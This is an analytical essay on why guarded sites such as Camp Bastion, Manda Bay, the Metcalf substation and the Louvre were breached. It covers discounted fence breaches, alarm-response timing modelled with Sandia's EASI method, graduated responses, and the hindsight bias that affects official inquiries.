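Camp Bastion did have a problem with thieves. People came to the fence to steal metal they could sell, and Afghans often sent children to collect spent brass near the firing ranges on the western side. So when British patrols found holes in the fence, they had reason to suspect "scrappers", as the troops called the thieves. The Ministry of Defence told MPs that there were about nine breaches in 2011 and 12 in 2012 across the British and American sectors. According to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Afghanistan—Camp Bastion Attack* (2014), British personnel blamed the breaches on low-level scrapping and crime, and troops repaired those they found.

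Nobody knew who had made the holes in the fence. US Central Command's *Army Regulation (AR) 15-6 Investigation of the 14-15 September 2012 Attack* (2013) describes two surveillance videos of intruders who might have been thieves but might also have been scouts. In one, two people came through the fence at night, went near a laboratory beside the airfield and left by the same hole. In the other, someone looked around inside an empty guard tower and left.

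The American officer in charge of security on the Leatherneck side and the regional command's operations chief both thought someone was increasingly probing the base. The squadron that later lost six Harriers reported that it was concerned people outside were watching it. Major General Mark Gurganus, the Marine who commanded the region, was also worried about the breaches, but like many others he accepted theft as the explanation.

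The Americans reacted differently to a breach that their own guards saw. In late June 2012, an intruder got through the fence on the Leatherneck side and climbed a bank inside it before guards drove him off. The officer in charge then changed the tower guards' coverage, doubled the patrols outside the fence and added more inside it. In July and August, British patrols found three holes in the fence on the Bastion side. No guard had seen anyone make them, and the British unit attributed them to people collecting scrap metal.

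This seems the wrong way round. In June the guards noticed the intruder and got rid of him, so the perimeter had mostly worked. In July and August people got through undetected, which was a much more serious failure of the fence. But different officers ran the two sectors, so the contrast may reflect who was in charge more than how people think about intruders they have seen.

If a thief can cut a fence, walk in and leave without any guard noticing, so can a soldier. Even if the theft explanation was correct and those particular intruders were less of a worry, the fence still could not be trusted.

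One of the fifteen Taliban fighters survived, and much of what investigators know about the plan comes from his interrogation. He said planning had begun in 2011 and the attack was meant for July 2012, but a bomb went off early and killed several of the first team. The replacements trained for about two weeks, partly in breaching chain-link fences, and studied a sketch map of the base. On a night with almost no light, the fifteen crawled the last stretch to the fence, cut it and crossed the perimeter road one at a time.

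The nearest guard tower, about 150 metres away, was empty, as were more than half of Camp Bastion's 24 towers. The prisoner said that once the intruders were inside, a guard in another tower, about 250 metres away, shone a light towards them, but did nothing more after they moved into a gully. Investigators managed to interview only one guard from that tower, and he said he had not seen them. Both accounts could be true if he or the man on duty with him was routinely sweeping the light around.

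Nobody continuously watched the roughly 550 metres of ground between the fence and the airfield. The attackers crossed it, cut the coiled wire on the far side, and apparently got close enough to the Harriers to destroy them with hand grenades.

Neither inquiry found evidence that the people who made the earlier holes were scouting for the Taliban. The planners had information from inside the base, where more than 6,000 contractors worked, so they may not have needed to send anyone through the fence. The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded only that tolerating the breaches, and the poppy fields that farmers had planted up to the fence, increased the risk that Afghans would gather useful intelligence.

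The MPs were blunter about the defences, finding that leaving the nearest tower empty had contributed directly to the failure to detect the attackers early. They called the lack of attention to the risk of an assault from outside "complacent" and held British commanders partly responsible. The Ministry of Defence maintained that British errors had not been culpable and refused to show the committee the highest-level British report on the attack.

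The American investigators faulted two Marine generals, including Gurganus. US Central Command's *Executive Summary* notes that commanders dealt with virtually all the significant weaknesses soon after the attack, and infers that they had the means to do so earlier. This is persuasive about the empty towers, all of which had guards afterwards, but less so about measures that needed more troops or equipment, because those are much easier to get after an attack.

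### Sixteen quiet years at Manda Bay

At Manda Bay, the mistaken belief was that the whole site was safe. Nobody had attacked the base in the sixteen years since it opened, and the Americans stationed there had gone to the nearby village, pier and beach for years without incident. Most of them lived at Camp Simba, which had lights, barriers and manned towers. The airfield, about a mile away, did not yet have a fence. It began operating full-time in 2016, with up to 11 aircraft, but U.S. Africa Command found that its protection did not change to match.

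Sixteen years without an attack are weaker evidence of safety than they sound. A base that is attacked at random, once every ten years on average, would still have about a 20 percent chance of going sixteen years without an attack (*e* to the power −1.6). At Manda Bay only the last four years were really relevant, because before 2016 there was much less on the airfield to destroy. A base with that attack rate would have about a 67 percent chance of going four years without an attack.

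Since 2017, American forces in Kenya had been under a high alert level that applies when terrorist action is likely. It is hard to keep believing for more than two years that an attack is likely when people go to the beach and nothing happens.

The base also suffered from poor analysis of intelligence, which the U.S. Army review stressed, so complacency is not the whole explanation. General Paul Funk, who led the review, counted eight reports from before the day of the attack that together pointed to a growing threat, but not all of the relevant intelligence reached the people responsible for protecting the base. From 25 December 2019, nobody in the squadron that ran the base was analysing intelligence about threats to it, and the squadron's commander did not ask for a replacement analyst. Failing to ask looks like complacency, but a commander who never saw the warnings would naturally have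 trusted the quiet years too much.

The base's leaders asked for an airfield fence in November 2017 and had the money by April 2018, but it was not scheduled to be finished until about the end of 2021. A contractor cleared the surrounding vegetation in early autumn 2019, but the contract did not cover upkeep, and by January enough had grown back to hide the attackers.

U.S. Africa Command's investigators concluded that the attack would have succeeded even if all of these projects had been complete. Its commander, General Stephen Townsend, approved that finding but called the delays unacceptable, and added that troops could have used sandbags and wire while they waited. They could also have practised the plan for defending the base, but the senior sergeant responsible said they had "never exercised it", only "talked about it".

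The attack began before dawn on 5 January 2020, as two soldiers were driving along the runway to clear it of animals before a plane took off. According to a Department of Defense briefing, they saw shapes through a thermal scope and took them for hyenas. When they drove closer to make sure, al-Shabaab fighters hiding in the vegetation fired two rocket-propelled grenades at the truck, killing Specialist Henry Mayfield. It would be unfair to call the soldiers' mistake complacency, because their job was to look for animals and they did check what they had seen.

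The final estimate of the damage was $71.6 million, down from an initial $94 million. Both inquiries ruled out criminal negligence or misconduct as the direct cause of the losses. Funk, who looked more closely at individual leaders, judged that negligence by several people had left the airfield vulnerable.

Camp Bastion's commanders had relied on a similar record. Nobody had ever attacked the base on the ground, and the commanders mainly expected a vehicle bomb at a gate, an insider attack, or rockets and mortars. US Central Command found that most people interviewed seemed to rely too heavily on the lack of past attacks.

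The British also had a clue that Camp Bastion might be attacked. In July 2012, a Taliban attack on a base in Helmand failed when a bomb went off early and killed several of the attackers. Lieutenant-General David Capewell, who was in charge of British operations overseas, told MPs that the British had known about it, but he did not believe it had led commanders on the ground to conclude that Camp Bastion could be next. Going by the prisoner's account, the failed attack was almost certainly the first attempt on Camp Bastion itself.

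Expectations about the threat also affected what commanders would pay for. In March 2012, an Afghan interpreter drove a commandeered vehicle onto the airfield, and a British survey afterwards warned that people could also get in on foot. According to US Central Command, a joint steering group and the British headquarters both turned down a plan to restrict vehicles and pedestrians because it would cost too much and take too long for the threat they expected. They instead approved a ditch and bank to stop vehicles. A British official denied that his side had turned anything down, and the MPs saw no evidence that it had. The MPs also doubted that more fencing around the airfield would have helped much, which seems right, since the attackers had already cut through one fence.

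### Protesters who damage aircraft

The June 2025 break-in at RAF Brize Norton, a British air base, is a harder case because protesters may do serious damage without wanting to kill anyone. *Palestine group attacks RAF base, damages Voyager aircraft* (Allison, 2025) reported damage to two aircraft. New Lines Magazine's *How Britain Became a Country Full of Terrorists* describes members of the protest group Palestine Action entering on scooters and spraying the engines of two planes, putting them out of action at huge cost. These are press accounts rather than official findings, so they are a poor basis for judging what the guards did or should have done.

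The case does show that "harmless" can mean either that intruders will not hurt people or that they will not damage what the site protects. The protesters at Y-12 were fairly harmless in both senses, because hammers and paint can do little to a uranium vault. Aircraft engines are much easier to disable. A guard who correctly recognised a group beside a parked aircraft as protesters would have good reason not to shoot them, but would still need to protect the aircraft from them.

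Courts have struggled to classify intruders like these, even with months to do it. Six people stood trial after a break-in at an Israel-linked defence company's factory in Filton, near Bristol. In February 2026 the jury cleared all six of aggravated burglary and three of violent disorder, but could not agree on violent disorder for the other three. A retrial ended with four convictions for criminal damage and two acquittals, according to Bro Radio's *Four Palestine Action activists guilty over break-in at Israel-linked defence firm*. Woolwich Crown Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the court could find a terrorist connection at sentencing only if it was sure the legal test was met. A guard may have only seconds, but he just has to decide whether to call someone, which doesn't require certainty.

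### The case for assuming the best

Capewell gave the House of Commons Defence Committee a serious argument for treating intruders as harmless. Villages stood close to Camp Bastion's fence, and soldiers saw people near it every day. Some were trying to steal things, and some were children being silly. A soldier had to judge whether each one was "a gangster, a child, a criminal or a terrorist", and shooting a child for climbing a fence would have been a terrible mistake. Capewell said that troops had killed no children there. But they had killed an Afghan soldier who was trying to climb the fence on his way back from leave.

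That death shows the danger of assuming that intruders are attackers, and it makes the statistics more uncomfortable. If thieves committed about 20 breaches in two years and only one breach was an attack, treating every intruder as an attacker would have been wrong about 20 times for each time it was right. As with nuisance alarms, the harmless explanation was nearly always the best guess.

Capewell also argued that no commander can guard everything. The British had 37 bases in Helmand in 2012, and soldiers were dying elsewhere in the province. The combined British, American and Afghan complex at Camp Bastion had about 40 kilometres of fence. The Marine force in the region shrank from about 17,000 to 7,000 between March and September that year, and Gurganus's superiors refused his request for more security troops. Each guard in a tower was one fewer soldier for patrols or another base. The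 committee's chairman, James Arbuthnot, told Capewell this was the most effective thing he had said so far. But Arbuthnot had also asked whether commanders had shown a lack of imagination by preparing for the last attack rather than the next one, and Capewell declined to comment.

A shortage of troops is a better reason for leaving parts of a fence unguarded before any breach than for failing to follow up breaches afterwards. Nobody could watch 40 kilometres of fence closely all the time, but 12 breaches in a year is about one a month, and following those up takes far less work than guarding the whole fence.

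### Checking quickly without using force

Much of the disagreement goes away if guards separate how they treat an intruder from how quickly they find out what he is doing. How they treat him should depend heavily on how dangerous he seems, because a mistake can kill a child. But they should check almost as quickly when he seems harmless, since an unnecessary check usually wastes no more than a trip.

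| What guards do | If the intruder is harmless | If the intruder is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Assume he is harmless and don't check | Little or nothing lost | He may reach the target unopposed |
| Check at once, using force only if he threatens someone | A wasted trip, or a thief sent away | Earlier warning, with some danger to whoever checks |
| Treat him as an attacker on sight | They may kill an innocent person | They may stop him sooner |

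Capewell's examples are good reasons to avoid the last of these policies, but they do not support the first. He did not defend ignoring people, and said that reaction forces had arrested and thrown out children and thieves who got through the fence. British troops therefore seem to have dealt with the intruders they saw. Their weakness was in following up breaches that nobody had seen.

Besides repairing a hole, staff need to work out roughly when the intruder came through, what he could have reached, and why no guard or camera detected him. The simplest way to answer the last question is to send a colleague along the same route on a dark night, after warning the guards about the test so that they don't shoot him. If he gets through unseen, the site has a gap in its detection, regardless of who made the hole.

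The remedy then has to cover other stretches of fence with the same weakness. Two of the three unseen breaches on the Bastion side that summer were near Tower 8, but the attackers came in near Tower 16, so an extra guard beside the repaired holes would probably have missed them. A commander who concluded that people could get through wherever towers were empty or the ground was uneven might have put someone in Tower 16. That guard might still have missed men crawling in the dark, but he would have been about 100 metres closer to them than anyone on duty that night.

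Checking quickly can also be dangerous. The two soldiers at Manda Bay went to check an ambiguous shape, as careful guards should, and drove into an ambush. Where an armed attack is possible, guards should look first by camera or from behind cover, and report what they see before going closer. Armed guards hurrying in the dark may also shoot someone by mistake, so a policy of fast checks needs strict rules on opening fire.

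None of these dangers applied at the gates of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, where the guards could have checked the man's identity by telephone while he waited.

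## Slow escalation after the first alarm

The guards at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had time to make a phone call because the man at the gate was waiting for them to let him in. An intruder who has cut through a fence keeps going while the staff decide what to do, so even the right response can come too late to stop them.

### Six steps from alarm to action

A response has six steps. Someone notices the alarm, assesses it, decides what to do and dispatches responders, who then arrive and act. The table divides a hypothetical five-minute response among the first five steps.

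| Step | Example time | How it can take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 seconds | The operator is busy with another screen |
| Assess | 60 seconds | There is no usable picture, so someone has to go and look |
| Decide | 40 seconds | The operator has to find a supervisor |
| Dispatch | 30 seconds | The message leaves out where the intruder is |
| Arrive | 160 seconds | Responders go to the wrong door or meet a locked gate |
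| Act | Not included | Responders are too few, or can't tell intruders from colleagues |

Mistakes at an early step also slow later steps. An operator who sees a man on camera without being able to tell which door he used may still send guards within seconds, but they will lose time looking for him.

### The chance of arriving in time

The standard estimate comes from Sandia Laboratories, where Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, described a method simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. The name stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. With one layer of detection, the chance of interruption is the product of three others:

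chance of detection × chance that the alarm reaches the responders × chance that they arrive before the intruder finishes

An operator who dismisses a real alarm, as happened at Metcalf in 2014, keeps it from reaching the responders, and one who takes too long to assess it delays them.

Suppose the sensor detects 90 percent of intruders and 95 percent of alarms get through. When the alarm sounds, the intruder has 240 seconds of work left on average, with a standard deviation of 72 seconds, and the responders need 300 seconds, with a standard deviation of 90. If the two times are independent and normally distributed, the responders are 60 seconds late on average, with a standard deviation of about 115 seconds (the square root of 72² + 90²). They arrive before the intruder finishes in about 30 percent of cases. The chance that they interrupt the intruder is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.30, or about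 0.26.

If assessment takes two minutes longer, the responders are 180 seconds late on average and arrive in time in only about 6 percent of cases. The chance of interruption falls to about 0.05. The table compares this with some other changes, with the standard deviations unchanged.

| Change | Chance of interruption |
|---|---|
| None | 0.26 |
| Assessment takes two minutes longer | 0.05 |
| The sensor never misses anyone | 0.29 |
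| The response is one minute faster | 0.43 |
| The response is two minutes faster, or barriers add two minutes of delay | 0.60 |

A perfect sensor would add very little here, because the site already detects most intruders and then usually gets to them too late.

*Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia training exercise, makes a similar point about a saboteur heading for plutonium in a reactor building. If guards take 146 seconds to respond, the chance of interrupting the saboteur is 0.54. Cutting the response time to 90 seconds raises the chance to 0.88, and adding two minutes of delay around the plutonium raises it further to 0.99. An extra sensor on the inner fence then makes no visible difference. If the sensor had been added before the other changes and caught 90 percent of climbers, the same method would have raised the chance from 0.54 to about 0.70.

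Students in the exercise must also find the critical detection point, the last place on the intruder's path where an alarm still leaves the responders enough time. With the slower guards, this is the saboteur's run to the reactor building, at the end of which he still needs 164 seconds to finish. Once he is through the building's doors, he needs only 104 seconds, so a sensor there would usually be too late.

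These estimates are better for comparing improvements than for predicting what will happen on a particular night. Real response times probably include more very slow cases than a normal distribution allows, because one confused message can delay everybody. The formula also covers events only up to the responders' arrival, so to estimate the chance that the site stops the intruder, an analyst has to multiply the result by the chance that the responders can overcome him.

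### Fourteen minutes at Metcalf

The shooting at PG&E's Metcalf substation on 16 April 2013 shows how a fairly quick police response can still be too late. Fugere, in *PG&E Metcalf Incident and Substation Security*, a presentation from the state regulator, gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:58 | Someone cuts an AT&T fiber-optic cable |
| 01:07 | Someone cuts a line belonging to another company, Level 3 |
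| 01:37 | The fence alarm goes off |
| 01:38 | The first transformer alarm goes off |
| 01:41 | A caller to 911 reports shooting |
| 01:51 | Police arrive |

The timeline ends there and does not record what the officers did at the substation or when they left. The shooting damaged 17 transformers and six circuit breakers, which lost about 52,000 gallons of oil.

The police came ten minutes after the emergency call, which is not especially slow for a substation at night. But damage to the first transformer began within about a minute of the fence alarm. Even if the alarm operator had called the police at 01:37, a ten-minute response would have brought them there at 01:47, nine minutes after the damage began. Better assessment of the alarm might have limited the damage but could not have prevented it.

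A gunman can hit a transformer from outside the fence, so the fence does not delay him. In terms of the formula, when the alarm sounds he has almost no work left before the first damage. Police who reach the gate may still have to search a large, dark area outside the site to find him, and they would be wise to wait for someone from the utility before entering a damaged high-voltage yard.

The cut cables were the only warning that came early enough. If police had set out at the second cut and taken ten minutes, they would have reached Metcalf 20 minutes before the fence alarm. It would be harsh to blame anyone for missing this warning, because cables fail for many ordinary reasons and these two belonged to different companies. The regulator's list of longer-term work included better coordination with communication companies and the police. A rule requiring a phone call and a camera check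 after two cable failures near a critical substation would have cost very little.

### Four minutes at the Louvre

The thieves who robbed the Louvre in Paris wanted small objects and took them in minutes. On the morning of 19 October 2025, they used a lift on a truck to reach a balcony, cut through a window of the Apollo Gallery and stole eight French crown jewels, worth €88 million by one estimate.

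Culture ministry inspectors investigated first, followed by a National Assembly committee. Much of the detail comes from sworn testimony to that committee on 5 February 2026. The inspectors' evidence is in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), and that of Patrice Faure, the Paris police prefect, is in its *Compte rendu n° 40* (2026).

| Time | Event | Who gave the time |
|---|---|---|
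| 9:30 | The lift truck parks on the pavement | Faure |
| 9:34 | The window alarm goes off | Inspectors |
| 9:35:33 | The control room phones the local police station | Inspectors |
| 9:37 | Police send the four nearest crews | Faure |
| 9:38 | The control room brings up the outside camera's pictures | Inspectors |
| 9:39 | The first police car arrives | Faure |

The thieves needed roughly four minutes after the alarm and the police took five, very close to the worked example. The alarms performed well. The window alarm went off in two seconds and the display-case alarms instantly, and the Ministère de la Culture's *Enquête administrative confiée à l'IGAC à la suite du vol* says that staff followed their procedures.

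Only one of the two outside cameras near the window was working. According to Noël Corbin, who led the inspectors, its pictures were poor but clearly showed the thieves preparing and riding up to the balcony. Nobody saw this live because the control room had too few screens. Staff did look at the feed from a camera inside the gallery and saw two men with power cutters, but they could not see how the men had got in because a blind covered the window. The Pulse of NH's *French watchdog details uncertainty over Louvre security cameras during heist* places the camera that filmed the thieves' approach inside the gallery, but the inspectors' testimony describes one camera outside and another inside.

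The control room therefore called the police without giving the entry point. The window alarm should have identified it, but the inspectors said staff were panicking and the messages were unclear. Private guards from Securitas, who were outside the building, did not learn for more than two minutes that the thieves had come in from the riverside.

According to Corbin, the police assumed that the thieves had entered through the glass pyramid, drove there, and passed the departing thieves on the way. Faure did not think any minutes had been lost. He said some officers went to the perimeter while others went to find museum staff, who knew where the theft was. Faure had started his job at about the time of the theft and was relying on records. Both accounts may be partly right, since there were four police crews.

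The Associated Press' *Louvre thieves escaped with just 30 seconds to spare, Senate inquiry finds* (2025) made the 30-second margin famous, although the findings came from the ministry's inspectors, who had presented them to the Senate. Corbin's own wording was looser, and Security Management's *Investigators Find That Avoidable Security Failures Enabled Louvre Heist* quotes him as saying "give or take 30 seconds". This probably means "very nearly", because the official times are not accurate enough to support an exact figure. The inspectors said the museum's emergency police alarm was activated at 9:36, while Faure said 9:37, a difference twice as large as the margin.

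Corbin named three ways to gain the missing time: spotting the thieves before they broke in, fitting a stronger window, and telling responders exactly where to go. Telling responders where to go looks the most promising, since the Securitas guards' wait alone was at least four times the margin. A stronger window could have gained as much time, since the glass lasted about three seconds and the display cases lasted about two minutes.

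Even so, 30 seconds might not have been enough, because the guards would still have had to stop men carrying power cutters, which the formula leaves out. When the guards did arrive, they kept the thieves from destroying evidence, including DNA traces that later helped identify them.

### Warnings the museum already had

A national security institute audited the Louvre in 2017 and warned that an attack on it could have dramatic consequences. The jeweller Van Cleef & Arpels then audited the Apollo Gallery, in 2018 according to the inspectors and in 2019 according to others. It identified the balcony as a weak point within reach of an extendable ladder. Portier and Corbière (2026) write in the committee's final report, *Rapport sur la protection du patrimoine national et la sécurisation des musées*, that the jeweller's audit described the method the thieves would use.

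The jeweller recommended stronger display cases and windows, infrared beams along the balcony, and a camera to watch it. The museum replaced the cases but did not do enough about the windows, which were another department's responsibility. It also decided not to reinstall a metal grille it had removed from the window in 2003, reasoning that firefighters needed to get in that way. Nobody had asked the firefighters, who later told the inspectors that a grille with an automatic release would have been fine.

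Some of this criticism benefits from hindsight. The committee's chairman, Alexandre Portier, said the 2017 audit gave every item the highest priority, which gave managers little help in deciding what to do first. The failure to act on the jeweller's audit is harder to excuse because that audit dealt with this gallery. It was so confidential that hardly anyone seems to have read it, and Laurence des Cars, who became the museum's president in 2021, said she had not known about it. In its own risk register, the museum lowered the score for intrusion from 12 to 8 out of 64.

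The Louvre also put off small repairs while it waited for a large project. It began planning a new security system in 2017 but had spent only €3 million of the planned €83 million by the time of the theft, according to The Straits Times' *After a year in turmoil, the Louvre faces uncertain future* (2026). According to a 2024 staff-safety document quoted by Portier and Corbière, managers refused requests to replace obsolete alarm and surveillance equipment because the new system was coming. Des Cars replied that the plan she inherited had left out cameras around the perimeter and needed more work. Her criticism was fair, but the museum could have installed a few outside cameras while revising the plan.

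### The case for a graduated response

In a graduated response, guards start small and escalate as they learn more. They might check a camera first, then send one or two people, and call an armed team only if those people find something dangerous. This is slower than sending everyone at once, but there are good reasons to accept the delay.

The most serious risk is that armed responders may shoot someone harmless, as sharpshooters at Y-12 said they might have done. A guard who arrives expecting an attack has very little time to recognise a protester or a roofer.

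More armed people can also endanger one another. When the police met the museum's guards outside the Louvre, nobody intervened because, according to Corbin, nobody knew who was who. That confusion may have helped the thieves, but a shooting would have been much worse. The museum can have 30,000 visitors in a day, and its staff followed their instructions to move visitors to safety first. The committee's rapporteur, Alexis Corbière, agreed that this was the absolute priority, even though the jewels were lost.

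Sending everyone to the first alarm is also risky, because an attacker can set off one alarm to draw guards away from another part of the site.

An intruder can finish while the guards are still escalating their response. At Manda Bay, the attackers had the airfield to themselves for nearly twenty minutes. A small first response also puts the responders at risk, and the guard who first met the Y-12 protesters was alone. Guy Tubiana, a museum security adviser who worked on the Louvre inquiry, argued that French museums had moved too far from protecting art towards welcoming visitors. He wanted specialist intervention staff to act earlier and a few police officers to patrol inside the Louvre.

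As at Camp Bastion, the case for restraint applies mainly to the use of force, so guards can set off as soon as an alarm sounds, while the operator is still checking the camera, and turn back if the cause is a fox. In the invented five-minute response, this would save the 100 seconds spent assessing and deciding before the guards leave. The chance of interrupting the intruders would rise from 0.26 to about 0.54 with the same guards, weapons and rules on opening fire.

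Sending guards immediately to every alarm would waste many trips. With 50 nuisance alarms a day and ten minutes per trip, guards would spend more than eight hours a day on them, and would probably start to dawdle. That might be acceptable at a uranium store, but not at most substations. One way to reduce the trips would be to send guards immediately only when two different sensors on the same stretch of fence go off together.

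### Faster without more force

The easiest delay to shorten is often the one between the alarm and the first useful picture. The Louvre had too few screens to show every camera at once, but an operator needs only one screen if an alarm automatically brings up the nearest camera. That way, an operator could have seen the lift within seconds of the window alarm, since the camera facing it was working.

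Faure thought that software that spots unusual movement would have raised the alert even sooner. That is plausible, but he also said that a van parked beside a building is an everyday sight in Paris, so the software might produce many nuisance alarms. It would be better to keep vehicles away from the walls, or to give the control room a list of expected works so that staff notice an unlisted lift. If police had set off at 9:31 and taken two minutes, as the crews did that day, they would have arrived before the thieves broke the window.

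The operator can decide faster if they can send guards without asking anyone. The site can settle in advance which alarms justify this and who may escalate further. A fixed order for dispatch messages helps people under stress: the place first, then the number of intruders, then what they are carrying. Everyone who may have to respond should hear the same message at the same time. At the Louvre, "riverside window" would have been enough to send the guards and the police to the right side of the building.

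A response plan is unlikely to work the first time people try it. Faure told the committee that a plan is valid only after people have tested it several times, which had not happened at the Louvre. According to the inspectors, only 3 percent of the department's reception and security staff had training in theft and intrusion in 2024. Some were so shocked during the theft that colleagues had to lead them out of the gallery. After the Metcalf shooting, *Regulation of Physical Security for the Electric Distribution System* (Brinkman, Chen and colleagues, 2015) recommended surprise inspections, simulated events and regular alarm tests for California's utilities. Drills should involve the local police, who need to know which gate to use, who will unlock it and how to recognise the site's guards.

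Barriers can delay intruders where responders can't arrive any faster. The Louvre has since put a grille on the window. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu*, the museum's new president expected in June 2026 to have a new control room that October and perimeter cameras in early 2027. AFP's *Un an après le casse du siècle, le Louvre très vulnérable* (2026) reported in October that the museum had installed perimeter cameras and started renovating the control room, so the cameras may have come early or only in part. The museum has had a security director since July 2026, nine years after the first audit criticized it for scattering responsibility for security across several departments.

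## How much the inquiries can prove

After a break-in, investigators can nearly always find a broken camera, a missed warning or an untrained guard. This does not prove that such failures cause break-ins, because they might find the same things at a site that nobody has ever broken into. The argument from the inquiries needs three premises:

1. The same failures come before many breaches.
2. They are rarer at sites that nobody breaches.
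3. Without them, the breaches would have failed or done less harm.

The inquiries support the first premise fairly well and the third in some cases. They offer very little evidence for the second.

### Seven cases and five patterns

In the table, "found" means investigators reported the failure, "not found" means they examined that part of security but didn't report the failure, and "not examined" means the published findings don't cover that part.

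| Case | Alarms discounted | Repairs left undone | Security run down to save money | Intruders thought harmless | Slow response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, 2012 | Found | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Camp Bastion, 2012 | Not found; the fence had no alarm | Not found | Found, but the British dispute it | Found | Not found |
| Metcalf, 2013 | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
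| Metcalf, 2014 | Found | Not found at the substation, though PG&E's repairs were often slow | Found | Not found; nobody saw the thieves | Found |
| Manda Bay, 2020 | Not found | Not found, though the fence was late | Not found | Found | Found |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2018 to 2021 | Found, but only for failed identity checks | Found | Found | Found | Not examined; no known intruder |
| Louvre, 2025 | Not found | Found | Found, as postponed spending | Not found | Found |

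No pattern appears in every case, so a breach does not require any particular failure. Cost-cutting appears most often, in five of the seven cases, though two of those are debatable. Soldiers guarded Camp Bastion, so a breach can happen without a contractor seeking profit. At Metcalf in 2014, the fence sensors worked and the thieves still got in. People's conduct mattered more there, even after the burglary. According to PG&E, the foreman who found the hole did not call the grid control center, although the rules required it, and staff there heard nothing for almost five hours.

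The table makes the five patterns look slightly better supported than they are. They were drawn from these same inquiries, so their fit isn't an independent test. A fairer test would be to apply the current list, unchanged, to the next break-in. Slow response is also close to inevitable in any list of successful attacks, because most would have failed if responders had arrived in time.

### Sites that never get an inquiry

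Suppose a country has 1,000 guarded sites and intruders get into ten of them. Investigators find that eight of the ten had cameras that had been broken for months. Whether broken cameras made a breach more likely depends on how many of the 1,000 sites had them, which inquiries into the ten breaches would not show. If 800 sites had them, the breach rate is 1 percent with broken cameras (8 in 800) and 1 percent without (2 in 200), so broken cameras made no difference. If only 200 sites had them, the rates are 4 percent (8 in 200) and 0.25 percent (2 in 800), so a site with broken cameras was sixteen times as likely to be breached.

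Break-ins that guards stop rarely lead to a public inquiry. The guards at Camp Leatherneck who drove off an intruder in June 2012 probably appear in an official report only because the Taliban attacked that September.

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is a partial exception, because the regulator was investigating broken detectors, not an intrusion. The plant apparently had large gaps in its detection for months and nobody exploited them. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants repaired detectors promptly, so comparing them with Kashiwazaki-Kariwa can help explain why its repairs were slow. The comparison can't show whether slow repairs lead to breaches, because none of the three plants had a known break-in by an outsider.

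The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Maintenance and Testing of Intrusion Detection and Alarm Systems* (2017) is a rare audit of sites that had not just been breached. Auditors visited the Hanford nuclear site and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, both in Washington State, and the Pantex weapons plant in Texas. They reviewed test records and tested a sample of the alarms. They saw no sign that the sites were managing maintenance or testing badly, and they did not criticize the laboratory.

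The auditors did find milder versions of familiar problems at the other two. Hanford has one alarm system for its nuclear material and another for everything else, and it tracked false and nuisance alarms only on the first. The same officers can respond to both, so many harmless alarms from ordinary buildings might affect how they respond to the serious ones. Hanford's records also didn't show whether technicians had acted on failed tests. One sensor failed a test and later passed after somebody worked on it, but the auditors couldn't tell whether the failed test had prompted the work.

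Pantex had 56 security work orders open, some dating back to 2011, and managers did not know their status. When staff checked, only 17 were still valid. The other 39 were finished, duplicated or no longer needed. These were mostly lower-priority jobs, so they are hardly comparable to Y-12's broken camera.

The audit gives the second premise some support, because three sites without a recent breach were in better shape than Y-12 had been. But the auditors chose the sites by judgement, partly for their size and past alarm rates, and said that the results applied only to those sites. Even three good results from a random sample of three would be consistent with up to 63 percent of all sites having serious problems, at 95 percent confidence. The sites had also had about four years to learn from the breach at Y-12, which the auditors cited as a reason for the audit.

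Pantex looks worse in another audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management of Infrastructure at the Pantex Plant* (2016). According to POGO's *IG Shows Pantex Contractor Underreporting Maintenance Issues*, the contractor reported a backlog of 4,002 maintenance tasks and left out another 8,714. Those figures cover the plant's infrastructure in general, so they are weak evidence about its alarms. But they suggest that a contractor can underreport its maintenance backlog for some time without any intruder exposing it.

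### What investigators know that guards did not

Investigators know how the break-in ended, which can make earlier warnings look clearer than they were. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the original experiments on this effect. Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group read nothing about the outcome. Each of four other groups read that a different outcome had occurred, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the facts in the passage.

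In six versions of the experiment, usually with 13 to 20 students in a group, students judged an outcome more likely if they had read that it happened. The difference appeared in all 24 comparisons and averaged 10.8 percentage points. For example, students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34 percent chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57 percent. The outcome they read also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who read of a British victory gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution.

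Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, 80 students who knew the supposed outcome answered as they thought they would have without it, and the average effect was still 9.2 points. In a third, with 94 students, some had to guess the estimates of other students who did not know the outcome. They overestimated how likely those students thought the reported outcome was, by 8.7 points on average. This experiment comes closest to an investigator's task, which is to judge what a guard or commander should have expected at the time.

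The comparison with inquiries is plausible, since Fischhoff later wrote in *Hindsight bias* that Roberta Wohlstetter's book about Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his work. After that attack, people blamed a Navy commander for missing signals buried in noise.

Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success was a 2021 study whose first part had 890 participants. One of the failures, a 2025 study, concluded that the original experiment does not replicate well. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. Also, none of the participants in these experiments was a professional investigator with months to study the evidence.

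Hindsight can distort some findings much more than others. The camera at Y-12 had been broken for six months, and that fact doesn't depend on the break-in. But the claim that Camp Bastion's commanders should have seen the holes in their fence as a sign of danger depends on how alarming those holes looked before the attack. Similar claims about the intelligence reports at Manda Bay and the cut cables at Metcalf have the same weakness. A bias of ten points could make a reasonable decision look like a blunder. Fischhoff found that the effect was larger for less likely outcomes, and an attack on any particular base is far less likely than anything he asked about.

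### Familiar causes and missing details

Investigators also tend to find the kinds of cause they know how to look for. Within days of the 2014 burglary, PG&E (2014) gave "human error" as the apparent cause, saying staff had not dealt properly with the fence alarms. Its full review attributed the same mistakes to inadequate training and supervision. Both explanations are reasonable, but they concern only the operators and their managers. The review team consisted mostly of specialists in work procedures and performance, plus an investigator from corporate security. Such a team is probably more likely to notice a missing procedure than, say, a badly designed fence.

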